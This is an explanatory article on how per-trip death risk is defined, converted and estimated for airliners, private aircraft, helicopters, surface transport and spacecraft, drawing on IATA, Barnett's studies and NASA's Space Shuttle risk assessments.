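# Failure rates in passenger transport and how much risk per trip is acceptable

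## What a risk per trip measures

Airliners, space capsules, experimental aircraft and deep-diving submersibles all carry people, and all of them sometimes fail. People usually compare their danger by how often trips end badly, but a passenger about to board wants to know the chance of dying on this particular trip. That chance is hard to know because people can observe only how trips end, and nearly all of them end well.

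The per-trip failure probability, written *p*, is the chance that one flight or dive ends in the loss of the craft or the death of someone aboard. A figure for *p* means little unless the reader knows which of these two events it counts. Official statistics and news reports also mix both with less serious events.

### Missed goals, accidents, lost craft and deaths

A mission can miss its goal without hurting anyone. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost manoeuvrability as it approached the International Space Station on a test flight with two astronauts aboard. It regained control before docking and no one was injured, but NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the lost manoeuvrability and the financial damage. The astronauts' unplanned stay in space lasted nine months, according to Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order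 of mishap*. Under NASA's (2014) classification, a mishap is Type A if it causes $2 million of damage, the loss of a crewed aircraft's hull or a single death, so the number of Type A mishaps is a poor guide to how often crews die.

The term "accident" is nearly as loose. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts any event between boarding and disembarking that substantially damages the aircraft or causes death or serious injury, with some exclusions. Large Western-built jets had 306 accidents from 2016 to 2025, only 31 of which were fatal.

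The same decade had 81 hull losses, the industry's term for loss of the aircraft, and everyone survived in 57 of them. Seven of the 31 fatal accidents were not hull losses. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) defines a hull loss as damage beyond economic repair, so an old aircraft with little resale value becomes a hull loss after damage that an owner would have repaired on a new one.

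Even the number of fatal accidents depends on which deaths and crashes are counted. In October 2025 a cargo 747 left the runway in Hong Kong and killed two people in a ground vehicle, while all four people aboard survived. Both manufacturers leave Air India Flight 171 out of their 2025 figures because its cause was still undetermined when they published. That crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground, more than all the accidents they counted that year combined.

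NASA treats loss of the vehicle the same as loss of the crew, according to an interview that Boing Boing (2011) published about the agency's requirements for space taxis. This is reasonable for a capsule, because losing the craft usually means losing the people aboard. The same measure would badly mislead an airline passenger, since about 70% of recent jet hull losses killed nobody.

### Units and how to convert them

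Once the event is defined, a rate is the number of events divided by a measure of exposure, such as flights, hours, kilometres, passengers carried or years. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003) has almost all the figures needed to convert between these units. From 1992 to 2001, ten major US airlines made 54,061,237 domestic nonstop flights, with an average of 101.9 passengers and an average length of 1,157 kilometres. On those flights 433 passengers died, 232 of them aboard the four aircraft hijacked on September 11. The data are old, but the same calculations work with newer figures. The table also relies on two assumptions, that the average flight lasts two hours and that one traveller takes 50 flights a year.

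| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per flight | 433 ÷ 54.06 million | 8.0 per million |
| Risk to one passenger, per flight | 8.0 per million ÷ 101.9 | 79 per billion (1 in 12.7 million) |
| Risk to one passenger, per kilometre | 79 per billion ÷ 1,157 | 0.068 per billion |
| Risk to one passenger, per hour | 79 per billion ÷ 2 | 39 per billion |
| Risk to one passenger, per year | 79 per billion × 50 | 3.9 per million |

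The first two rows are easy to confuse, but they differ by a factor of a hundred. Eight deaths per million flights corresponds to a risk to each passenger of 79 per billion flights, because about a hundred people share each flight. That risk also depends on which events are counted. It falls to 36 per billion flights without the hijackings, which Boeing and Airbus would exclude as hostile acts.

Dividing deaths by passengers carried answers a question that the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett likes to put in terms of paper. Draw one used boarding pass at random, suggests Barnett (2019), and ask for the probability that its owner did not survive. The trouble is that a crash into a mountain then weighs three times as much with 150 people aboard as with 50, though it is no worse a sign of how safe flying is. Barnett and Alexander Wang proposed a remedy in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality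 Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They add up the share of passengers who died on each flight and divide by the number of flights:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights and V is the sum of those shares, so a crash with no survivors adds 1 to V and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. The main US airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. Many passengers survived, so V was only 6.63 and Q was about 1 in 6.5 million. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 18,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash.

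Risks this small are awkward to read. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, recommend expressing them in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, a unit suggested in the 1970s by Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis. Their example in Plus, a mathematics magazine, is a general anaesthetic, which carries a risk of 10 micromorts, or 1 death in 100,000 operations. The average US flight in the table carried 0.08 micromorts. A trip with a 1-in-1,000 chance of death carries 1,000 micromorts.

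### When to count trips

A rate per kilometre makes sense for driving because the danger builds up along the way. According to *American Scientist*, the risk to a driver on rural US interstates, the safest roads, was 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres. At that rate, driving the length of an average flight was about 65 times as risky as flying it, and the two were equally risky at a distance of 18 kilometres.

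The risk of a flight hardly depends on its distance. Landing takes up about 1% of a typical short flight but accounted for 35% of fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025, by Boeing's count, while cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. Boeing computes its rates per departure because accidents track departures more closely than hours or miles. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) found the same in older US data. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled domestic jet flights over twenty years, only one began at cruising altitude, and the flights that crashed were, if anything, shorter than average. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore roughly three times as risky as flying nonstop, though the distance is practically the same. An airline could also improve its record per kilometre by flying longer routes, without making any flight safer.

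Deep dives are similar. Each dive loads the hull with pressure on the way down and unloads it on the way up, so if the main danger is that this cycle makes the hull fail, risk is best measured per dive. Time at depth brings other hazards, such as problems with the air supply, but distance travelled is almost irrelevant.

Spaceflight needs two counts. The limits described in the *Boing Boing* interview were a 1-in-500 chance of losing the crew during ascent, another 1 in 500 during entry, and 1 in 270 for the whole mission. What drives the last figure is mostly micrometeorites and orbital debris, which threaten the craft for up to 210 days. Ascent and entry are dangers per flight and debris is a danger per day, so a limit for a seven-month mission cannot simply carry over to a weekend in orbit. (The limits are also tighter together than they look. A capsule that only just met both 1-in-500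 limits would already be at 1 in 250 before meeting any debris, and would fail the overall one.)

Aircraft certification uses risk per flight-hour. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, engineers calculate the probability of a given failure on each flight in an aircraft's life, take the average, and divide it by the average flight length, so that one threshold can apply to all models. Large jets cruise at about the same speed, so a rate per hour is roughly proportional to deaths per passenger-mile. But a limit of one in a billion per hour permits ten times as much risk on a ten-hour flight as on a one-hour flight, though each has one take-off and one landing. The risk per flight is the hourly rate multiplied by the flight's duration. Boeing counted 78.3 million flight-hours and 33.1 million departures in 2025, or about 2.4 hours per flight, so one in a billion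 per hour is about 2.4 in a billion for the average flight.

### Repeated trips

A person who survives one trip with probability 1 − *p* survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the risk is the same each time and the trips are independent. The chance of dying somewhere along the way is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip, the chance of dying over 100 trips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Simple multiplication gives 10%, which is slightly too high because only someone who has survived the earlier trips can die on a later one. Multiplying is fine for airline risks, where the difference is negligible, but not for large risks. For 1,000 trips at 1 in 1,000 each, it gives a 100% chance of death, while the actual chance is about 63%.

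The same *p* matters differently to a passenger, a pilot and a regulator because they are concerned with different numbers of trips. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a passenger who goes once has a 99.9% chance of coming home and may think that good enough. A pilot who makes 100 such trips a year has a 9.5% chance of dying within the year and a 63% chance of dying within ten. A regulator can use *p* to predict total losses. Commercial jets made about 35.2 million flights in 2025, according to Airbus, which counted six losses. At 1 in 1,000, there would have been about 35,000, or nearly a hundred a day.

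Regulators also care how many people are aboard. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions*, a text on launch and re-entry safety, separates individual risk from collective risk. If a craft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost on a trip, and its loss kills everyone aboard, each occupant's risk is 1 in 1,000 whether it carries two people or two hundred. But the expected number of deaths per trip is a hundred times higher with two hundred aboard.

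Both conditions on the formula can fail. The first is constant risk. A component that breaks at a steady rate per hour gives the same risk on every flight only if somebody checks it before each one. Otherwise, the chance that it has already broken grows with every flight. With a failure rate of one in a million per hour and nine-hour flights, the chance that the part is broken is 9 in a million by the end of the first flight and nearly 1 in 100 by the end of the thousandth. If the part is a backup, nobody notices the failure until the part is needed. Fatigue in a hull can also raise the risk, while experience and repairs can lower it. In all these cases, the calculation should multiply the survival chances of the individual trips instead of raising one of them to a power.

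Risks on separate trips are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose one operator in ten has a design flaw that kills on 1 trip in 100, and the other nine pose no risk. A passenger who picks an operator at random faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death on the first trip. Over 100 trips, the risk is 9.5% if the passenger picks at random each time and 6.3% if the passenger stays with the first choice. No operator carries the average risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip, so nine in ten passengers who stay with their first choice face no risk, while the tenth faces 1 in 100 per trip, or 63% over 100 trips.

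### Where the numbers come from

Some figures for *p* are observed frequencies, meaning failures divided by trips. An observed frequency can serve as a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable trips, before considering what is particular about this one. Deciding which trips are comparable is difficult, especially for unusual craft, but less so for airline passengers. An article at the University of Bielefeld gives the example of a high-risk driver and a low-risk driver in adjacent seats on a jet. Their chances of dying differ on the road but are nearly the same on the aircraft, so an average over passengers fits each of them fairly well.

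An observed frequency is only an estimate of the probability, and for rare events the estimate can be far off. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's death risk per flight was about five times that of its main competitors. In the decade before, it had been about a fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was about a 1-in-9 chance that the unluckiest would have a record as bad as USAir's. *American Scientist* similarly warned that its own figures describe the years studied and do not predict the future.

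When failures are too rare for counts to give a reliable risk, engineers calculate it from the chances of the component failures and errors that could cause a disaster. NASA does this with probabilistic risk assessment, which it uses mainly for rare, severe events with limited statistical data. If a disaster requires two parts to fail on the same trip, and each fails independently on 1 trip in 1,000, the calculated risk is 1 in a million per trip. The accuracy of the result depends on the input probabilities, the assumption of independence and the list of possible failures. NASA's 1 in 270 was a limit on calculated risk of this kind, not an observed rate of crew deaths.

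A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, given everything they know, that the craft will come back. An experienced engineer's belief may deserve a lot of weight, and for a new design there may be little else to go on. But when written as "1 in 1,000", a belief looks the same as an observed frequency or a calculation. One check is to ask how many trips the craft and others like it have made. After fifty trips, the lowest observed frequency above zero is 1 in 50, so a figure of 1 in 1,000 based on those trips is a calculation or a belief.

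## How often airline flights and other everyday journeys end in death

Airliners fly so often that one year of data gives a rough death rate. In 2025 they made 38.7 million flights, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), an airline trade body. There were 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, and 394 people aboard died.

### From accidents to deaths

These counts give three different rates.

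| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate | 51 ÷ 38.7 million | 1.32 per million flights (1 in 760,000) |
| Fatal-accident rate | 8 ÷ 38.7 million | 0.21 per million flights (1 in 4.8 million) |
| Fatality risk | about 6.6 ÷ 38.7 million | 0.17 per million flights (1 in 5.9 million) |

The accident rate is more than six times the fatal-accident rate because 43 of the 51 accidents killed nobody. The most common accidents were tail strikes, landing-gear trouble, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Fatality risk is lower than the fatal-accident rate because some people survive fatal accidents. IATA calculates it from the share of people aboard who died in each accident, much as Barnett and Wang did for US passengers. A risk of 0.17 per million over 38.7 million flights implies that the eight fatal accidents were equivalent to about 6.6 crashes without survivors.

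One of the eight, the cargo 747 crash in Hong Kong, added nothing to the fatality risk because everyone aboard lived. The crash of a UPS cargo jet at Louisville, Kentucky, added 1 to the sum because it killed all three crew members. That is slightly more than Air India Flight 171 added, since 241 of the 242 people aboard died. Fatality risk therefore measures how often aircraft are lost with the people in them, and is only a rough guide to a passenger's risk of dying.

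Some press reports have given 0.03 per million as the general risk of flying. That figure is the five-year average for IATA's member airlines alone. For all airlines, the average from 2021 to 2025 was 0.12, four times as high. (The all-airline figure for the single year 2023 also happened to be 0.03, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).)

Official counts can differ on whether a year was better than the last. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, counted 85 accidents in 2025. Four were fatal, down from ten fatal accidents in 2024. By IATA's count, fatal accidents rose from seven to eight. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes some charter and repositioning flights but leaves out accidents with less costly damage. Their death tolls are close, at 387 and 394, but ICAO's includes people on the ground. ICAO puts the death rate at 78 per billion passengers,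 or about one death for every 12.8 million passengers.

### How few crashes lie behind a year's figure

Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342, caused over 77% of the deaths aboard in 2025. The PSA flight collided with a helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people aboard the plane. Without the Air India crash, the year's toll would have been 153, well below the five-year average of 198. The fatality risk, which does not account for aircraft size, would have fallen much less, from 0.17 to about 0.14.

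Eight fatal accidents in a year are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of a rare event. Eight accidents in 38.7 million flights are then compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any underlying rate from 0.09 to 0.41 per million flights. Pooling five years of data narrows this range to between 0.12 and 0.26 per million. IATA's rate for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, is based on about 31 accidents.

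Comparisons between groups of airlines can reverse from one year to the next. In 2024 the fatality risk was 0.08 per million for IATA's members and 0.00 for other airlines. In 2025 it was 0.07 for members and 0.48 for the others. These figures are not enough to conclude that non-members were safer in 2024 and became dangerous in 2025.

A very good year is just as misleading. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) reports that seven of the four billion passengers who took scheduled flights in 2017 died in accidents, or about 1 in 570 million. From 2008 through 2017, the risk was 1 in 7.9 million.

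### Fifty years of risk per boarding

Barnett's long-run figures are the best evidence of how far airline risk has fallen. They give the death risk per boarding: passengers killed divided by passengers carried. MIT News' *Study* reports the results, including the latest, from a paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Death risk per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
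| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. The last row covers only five years, with the pandemic in the middle. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), an article the insurance broker reprinted from the Flight Safety Foundation, puts the risk in those years at 1 in 11.1 million before Covid-19 and 1 in 17 million from March 2020.

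For most of his career Barnett preferred to measure risk per flight, but he changed his mind after comparing the aircraft that crashed with those that did not. From 2008 to 2017, aircraft with deaths aboard carried 62 people on average, while the average scheduled flight carried 102. Most passengers sit in larger aircraft, so the risk per flight overstated the danger to them. In *Moving Up*, Barnett (2013) found that the risk in a group of fast-developing countries was 1 in 6.6 million per flight but 1 in 16 million per boarding. The difference between the two measures is one reason IATA's fatality risk looks worse than Barnett's figures, and cargo flights are another.

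Barnett and Reig Torra took their data from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and IATA. They counted deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but kept deaths from Covid-19 separate, which would have far outnumbered the others. They estimate that infections caught aboard aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide by the end of 2022, mostly among people who had not flown themselves.

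The risk of death varies widely around the world average, and the study sorts countries into three groups by safety record. The first includes the United States, Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and China. The second includes India, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. From 2018 to 2022, the risk in each of these two groups was about 1 in 80 million per boarding. In the third group, made up of the remaining countries, it was 36.5 times that of the first, or about 1 in 2.2 million.

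Barnett first grouped countries by economic development and then tested whether the differences within each group were larger than chance would produce. He ran the tests on the share of people killed in each crash, because a few large crashes would dominate a test on the number of deaths. In the 2008–2017 data, chance could easily explain the differences among rich countries, but not those within the other two groups. China's risk was 1 in 79.6 million, about a tenth of that of the other countries in its group, and Eastern Europe had no deaths, so Barnett moved both into the safest group. This regrouping is a sensible way to describe the decade but a poor way to predict the next one, because a country moved up for a clean record may owe part of that record to luck. The gap between groups then looks wider than it is.

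The figure of 1 in 80 million depends heavily on single crashes. Seven accidents killed 153 passengers in the first two groups over five years, and 123 of them died in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. One more crash like Air India 171 would have more than doubled the risk from 1 in 80 million.

The decline may also not have continued. IATA's five-year average fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, but it was still 0.12 in 2025. Each of the last two averages is based on only about 20 full-loss equivalents, so chance could easily hide an improvement of 7% a year over so short a time. There may also have been no improvement.

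### Regions, jets and turboprops

IATA groups its figures by the region where each airline is registered, and they show the same spread as Barnett's groups. The figures are averages per million flights for 2021 to 2025.

| Region | Accidents | Fatality risk |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9.37 | 1.83 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 2.26 | 0.58 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.02 | 0.13 |
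| North America | 1.33 | 0.04 |
| North Asia | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Europe | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.01 | 0.00 |

Africa's fatality risk is 15 times the world average, a gap that is probably not due to chance. Smaller differences between regions are less reliable. North American airlines had seven times as many accidents per flight as North Asian airlines but the same fatality risk. African airlines made only about 0.9 million flights in 2025, so one crash that kills everyone on board adds 1.1 per million flights to the region's fatality risk for that year. The region's risk was zero in 2024 and 2.19 per million flights in 2025.

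The gap between jets and turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) is even larger. Over the five years, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights against 0.98 for jets, and a fatality risk of 0.77 against 0.04. In 2025, turboprops made about a tenth of the flights but had half of the fatal accidents.

Much of the difference in accident risk between turboprops and jets seems to lie in who operates the aircraft and where. Turboprops flown by IATA members had 1.16 accidents per million flights, not far above the rate for all jets, and their fatality risk was 0.17. The rates also rest on very little data once they are split by region and engine type. Turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had a fatality risk of 16.21 per million in 2025, which works out to one crash without survivors in about 62,000 flights.

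### Private flying, charter and helicopters

The United States has the best figures on flying outside the airlines. Official rates for such flying are usually given as fatal accidents per 100,000 flight-hours, because nobody keeps a full count of private flights.

| Kind of flying in the United States | Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Major scheduled airlines | 2024 | 0.0 |
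| General aviation | fiscal 2024 (estimate) | 0.68 |
| General aviation | fiscal 2026, to 24 August (estimate) | 0.52 |
| Helicopters, private and other non-charter | 2021–2025 | 0.47 |
| Helicopters, charter | 2021–2025 | 0.42 |
| On-demand charter, all aircraft | 2014 | 0.23 |

The airline figure comes from the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. General aviation is mostly private flying, including in amateur-built aircraft. Its 2024 rate was then the lowest since tracking began in 2009, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025), but there were still 195 fatal accidents and 337 deaths that year. The 2026 rate comes from *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), the newsletter of GAJSC, a joint government and industry committee, and may well change. General Aviation News' *Fatal Accident Rate Down So Far in FY 2026* (2026) reported an estimate of 0.47 in January.

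The helicopter rates come from the August 2026 edition of the *Monthly Safety Report* by the USHST, a US helicopter safety group. The rate for private helicopter flying has fallen from 0.81 in 2018–2022, while the rate for charter, which the group aims to halve, has risen from 0.33. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-13* covers charter as a whole only up to 2014. Business Jet Traveler's *NTSB Probes Top Safety Concerns in Part 135* reported that accident investigators have since found that charter and commuter operators still have more accidents than the airlines relative to how much they fly.

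How helicopters compare with airliners depends heavily on the unit used. IATA's five-year rate for airlines is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Assume, as before, that an airline flight lasts two hours and covers 1,157 kilometres, and that a charter helicopter trip lasts 20 minutes at 200 kilometres an hour. The helicopter then has about 8 times as many fatal accidents per trip as the airliner, 47 times as many per hour and 140 times as many per kilometre. All three ratios are correct, but the helicopter's rate per trip, about 1 in 700,000, is more relevant to a tourist deciding on a sightseeing flight, while the rate per hour is more relevant to a pilot who flies helicopters all year.

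At the 2024 rate, a one-hour private flight has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of a fatal accident, nearly 40 times the airline rate per flight. Each occupant's chance of dying is somewhat lower, because some people survive these accidents.

### Cars, trains and ferries

In *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes and Over Time*, the economist Ian Savage (2013) gives deaths per passenger-mile for the main American modes of surface travel. The table converts these rates to deaths per passenger-kilometre. His figures cover 2000 to 2009, so they are better for comparing modes than for judging today's risk. The trip lengths are assumptions, except for the flight.

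| Mode | Deaths per billion passenger-km | Trip length | Risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or light truck | 4.5 | 15 km | 68 per billion |
| Ferry | 2.0 | 10 km | 20 per billion |
| Commuter or intercity train | 0.27 | 40 km | 11 per billion |
| Airline | 0.04 | 1,157 km | 50 per billion |

Per kilometre, flying is safer than taking a train or ferry and about a hundred times safer than driving. Per trip, it ranks third, behind the train and the ferry, and a flight is nearly as risky as a short drive. The ferry figure is the least reliable, because ferry accidents are rare but can kill many people at once. When a Staten Island ferry hit a pier in 2003, 11 people died.

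The per-kilometre ranking is the right one for someone choosing how to travel a given distance. For a trip in a submersible or space capsule, the choice is whether to go at all, so the relevant measure is the risk of death per trip. That risk is below 1 in 10 million for every ordinary journey in the table.

### Why airline travel became safer

Barnett and Reig Torra measured the decline but did not try to explain it in detail. Barnett credits better technology, such as collision-warning systems, along with extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* attributes much of the decline to new generations of aircraft, a conclusion that suits Airbus as a manufacturer. All of these improved together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, though how each works is clear enough.

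Investigating a crash can lead to repairs on every aircraft with the same weakness, but only if investigators finish the report. According to IATA, 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023 had a final report, compared with 19% of those in Africa. Africa also has the highest risk. That fits the idea that investigation saves lives, though a shortage of money and inspectors could explain both the missing reports and the higher risk.

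Redundancy keeps a single failure from becoming a crash, since a second engine or hydraulic system can take over, and design rules limit the chance that both will fail. Crews train for problems the machinery cannot handle by practising engine failures and stalls in simulators, where mistakes hurt no one. Loss of control in flight has long been one of the leading causes of death in air accidents, and 2025 was only the second year in which IATA recorded no such accident. One year without any is weak evidence, for the reasons above, and ICAO still says loss of control is the category that needs the most attention.

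Independent audits may also help. Airlines on IATA's audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on it. But the airlines not on the registry fly mostly turboprops, so some of the difference would exist without audits.

Reporting matters more as crashes become rarer, because eight fatal accidents a year leave little to learn from. Airlines and charter companies therefore encourage crews to report mistakes and near misses. ACSF, a charter safety foundation, found in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* that all five of the most frequent types of event had declined among the operators in its programme. Fewer reports could also mean that crews had grown tired of reporting, but the foundation often received several accounts of the same event, which suggests otherwise. Airlines also fly often enough to discover rare faults, an advantage that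 diligence cannot replace. In 38.7 million flights a year, a fault that occurs once in a million flights will appear about 39 times, usually without killing anyone, while an operator that makes fifty trips will almost certainly never see it.

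## Spacecraft and experimental aircraft

NASA's Space Shuttle made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, about as many as the world's airlines now make in two minutes. Two Shuttle flights each killed all seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in 2003. Engineers kept studying the Shuttle's risk, so we can compare what people believed and what analysts calculated with what happened.

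| Figure | Kind | Chance of losing the Shuttle and crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | Belief | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | Belief | 1 in 100 |
| Assessment of 1998 | Calculation | 1 in 234 |
| Assessment of 2009 | Calculation | 1 in 85 |
| First flight | Calculation with hindsight | 1 in 12 |
| Last flights | Calculation | 1 in 90 |
| All 135 flights | Observed frequency | 1 in 68 |

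### What managers and engineers believed

When the Shuttle first flew, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its 1986 report that NASA's internal estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

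Feynman checked these beliefs against the history of solid-fuel rockets. Two such rockets helped lift each Shuttle, and a leak from one had destroyed Challenger. Of almost 2,900 earlier flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those failures were early flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, NASA might do better than 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. He also objected to NASA treating past successes as evidence of safety.

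Two losses in 135 flights are too few to estimate the risk precisely. If every flight carried the same risk, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of loss per flight runs from 1 in 19 to about 1 in 550. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is consistent with the record, since it gives a 39% chance of two or more losses. Under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, that chance is about one in a million.

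### Recalculating the risk with hindsight

For years NASA had no thorough calculation to check these beliefs against. Its engineers listed the ways parts could fail and judged how serious each failure would be, but they could not combine these judgements into one probability. NASA later built a probabilistic risk assessment with contributions from nearly 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others. The assessment used fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures and errors can combine or follow one another until they destroy the craft.

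In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated the average risk at 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The largest contributor was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris, at 1 in 277. The risk from debris shed during launch, which caused the loss of Columbia, was 1 in 840. It had been 1 in 250 in the previous version, before NASA accounted for reduced foam shedding and for new ways to inspect the craft, repair it in orbit or rescue the crew. The estimate excluded spacewalks, work on the ground and hazards from particular payloads.

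Hamlin and colleagues thought their result agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights up to then. That agreement only weakly supports the method, because the analysts knew how both crews had died and had included those accidents in the model, and because two losses are consistent with a wide range of results.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, then applied the same model to earlier flights. She chose flights that followed important events or redesigns and changed the model to match the craft at the time of each flight, but kept everything NASA had learned in thirty years about how a Shuttle could fail. According to Orr (2015), the model for the first flight included a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the craft during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew.

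All such entries added up to a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight, and the risk was still about 1 in 10 when Challenger was lost. Press reports gave slightly different figures. In *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, Pearlman (2011) cited a newspaper's figures of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 by 2011.

If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had been lucky, because it should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights and had only an 8% chance of reaching the 25th without one. The chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in those 25 flights was 27%, so the record is consistent with the estimate, but also with a somewhat lower one.

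John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said that NASA could not have known the real risk at the time. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tested this in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2014) by removing the lessons of the two accidents from the model. The calculated risk of the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They also found that the real risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown, so such an assessment would have given roughly 1 in 50.

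Shannon was therefore right that nobody could have calculated 1 in 10. But NASA could have calculated 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure. One early analysis, by Weatherwax, arrived at 1 in 35, while another, by Wiggins, put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Flight experience did not quickly settle the question either, since the 1998 assessment gave 1 in 234 five years before Columbia was lost.

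### Why early flights are the most dangerous

Most of the dangers missing from the early calculations involved one part of the craft damaging another. On Challenger, hot gas escaped through a joint in a solid rocket and struck the main fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the tank broke a panel on the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Testing a joint, a tank or a wing panel on its own rarely reveals this kind of damage. Test flights of the whole craft can, but they are too expensive to repeat often enough to find a failure that happens once in a hundred flights.

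Other rockets had the same trouble. Launchers worldwide failed on 390 of 4,378 attempts between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the total risk at the start was about ten times the risk that engineers understood for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket started with almost no hidden risk because its designers adapted the Thor rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. Engineers had learned which parts were unreliable from Thor's first year, when five of its ten launches failed.

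Engineers use the term "reliability growth" for the improvement that follows. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these rockets and the Shuttle, and found that the risk of loss typically halved after about 40 flights. Hamlin's results for the Shuttle show the risk falling more in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

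Passengers can judge a craft's risk better by assuming it falls in steps than by assuming it falls steadily with each flight. Flying makes a craft safer only when a failure or near miss exposes a weakness and someone repairs it. NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational after four test flights, and Challenger's last crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. That flight was the Shuttle program's 25th, and it was about as dangerous as the first.

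A change that fixes one problem can also add danger. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, in order to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%.

The rate of fatal flights fell even more steeply for the Soyuz spacecraft, as distinct from the rocket. Two of its first ten crewed flights, in 1967 and 1971, killed everyone aboard. It has since made well over a hundred crewed flights without a death.

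### What NASA requires of newer spacecraft

Before accepting a spacecraft, NASA now sets a limit on the risk of "loss of crew", meaning the death of the people aboard. The blog post *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* quotes the certification requirements for commercial capsules, which set the limit at 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission to the International Space Station, the same figure the *Boing Boing* interview gave. The requirements allow only 1 in 1,000 each for ascent and entry. The interview gave 1 in 500, possibly because the two risks together come to 1 in 500.

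A capsule that only just met all three limits would have a remaining risk of about 1 in 590 for the 210 days in orbit. If that risk builds up evenly from day to day, a three-day private trip in the same capsule would carry a total risk of about 1 in 490, nearly all of it from going up and coming down. That is still more than half the risk of the 210-day mission.

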